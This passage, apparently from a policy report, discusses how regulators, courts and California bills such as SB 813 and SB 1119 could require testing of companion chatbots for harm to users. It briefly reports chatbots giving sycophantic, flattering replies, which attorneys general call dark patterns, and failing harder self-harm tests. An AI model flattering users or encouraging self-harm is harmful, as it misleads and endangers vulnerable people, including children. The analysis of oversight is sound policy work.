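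A company may skip the outside evaluators if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, or if its model is as safe as one already proven safe. The second exception makes sense for a minor update. But if only the company's own tests show that the new model is as safe, the company can avoid the outside check by relying on the results the check was meant to verify.

### What regulators have demanded

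In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, before and after release. The orders were part of a study and did not impose a standard.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to major AI developers about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked the companies to test for these before release and to let independent evaluators publish their findings without company approval. The letter is only a request. In a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it describes such replies as "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine a person's ability to choose freely. Attorneys general already enforce consumer protection laws, so if a court accepted that description, they could act against a model's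 tendency to flatter without waiting for a law on AI testing.

### How a court could decide what counts as enough testing

A court can set a standard of testing after someone has been hurt. In a negligence case, it asks whether the company took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Imagine that it would cost $1 million to test a model with long conversations about suicide and fix what the test found, and that this would prevent a death with a probability of 30%. If the court put the loss at $10 million, P · L would be $3 million, and skipping the test would be negligent. Courts rarely do the calculation with real numbers, and nobody has good estimates of P for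 chatbots, because no study has linked test scores to what later happens to users.

A developer might answer that no other company ran such a test in 2024 either, which would help its case but not settle it. In a 1932 decision about barges lost in a storm, Hand held a tugboat company liable for not carrying working radio receivers, although most of the industry didn't carry them. He reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

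Published tests may gradually raise the standard. After OpenAI reported its results on emotional reliance in October 2025, other developers could not easily claim that such tests were unheard of. Transluce's public user profiles and scoring rules make a similar test cheaper, which reduces B. If a court treats a chatbot as a product, a family can also argue that the chatbot's design was defective because a safer one was feasible, and could cite a competitor's better results on the same conversations.

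The family would still have to show that the missing test would have revealed the fault and that fixing it would have made a difference. Courts are also slow. More than a year after the Raines sued, no court appears to have ruled on the substance of their case.

Liability can also discourage testing, because a bad score in the company's files may become evidence against it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal sensitivity already limits what AI companies share with one another about suicide prevention. SB 813 modestly offsets the discouragement to test. In a lawsuit over harm, a company can defend itself with an audit that follows the law's standards, but the audit is not conclusive and does not give the company immunity.

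Families can also cite specific duties in the new chatbot laws. Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm can sue over a missing crisis protocol or a failure to take measures against the fourteen behaviours. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law's risk assessment duty, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million.

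### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The argument for requiring outside checks by law is that voluntary checks miss the companies that most need them. A developer with poor test results has reason to refuse outside testers access, and one racing a competitor has reason to give them only a few days. A legal duty would apply to every company, so none would fall behind competitors by being careful. It could also give outsiders a chance to test the model before the public uses it, which they can't get for themselves.

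Privacy is the most serious objection. The most realistic tests use real conversations, and people who told a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts did not agree to let an auditor read those conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz list how to protect users while reporting on evaluations among the industry's unanswered questions. Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by using simulated users, as Transluce did, or by having the company run an outsider's grader on its own servers and release only the totals. With the second approach, the outsider has to trust the company to run the grader on the right conversations.

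Cost is a weaker objection for large developers than for small ones. Clinicians would need about 83 hours to read 500 replies at ten minutes each, which is trivial for a company with a billion users. An audit of all its policies and controls costs far more. Business groups told California's legislature that SB 1119 was burdensome, especially for startups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* records a software trade group's warning that auditing is expensive and the industry is still developing. SB 1119 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers the makers of many specialised companion apps, whose users may be especially likely to become dependent on them.

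A test written into law may also become outdated. If a law had required 99% on OpenAI's standard self-harm test, GPT-4o would have passed, despite doing much worse on the harder set. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that came close to requiring zero failures. As Newsday (2025) describes it, the bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots couldn't encourage self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would amount to a total ban. His concern was reasonable, because no finite test can establish a failure rate of zero.

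A law can avoid both problems by setting the duty and leaving the choice of test to people who can update it. It could require an outside evaluator to run the candidate and the current model on conversations the developer has never seen, replace those conversations regularly, and publish both scores. SB 813 does part of this by requiring the state agency to review its criteria for auditors as technology changes. But it lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, or hire none. If an agency assigned the evaluator and collected the fee from the developer, the evaluator would no longer have an incentive to please the developer.
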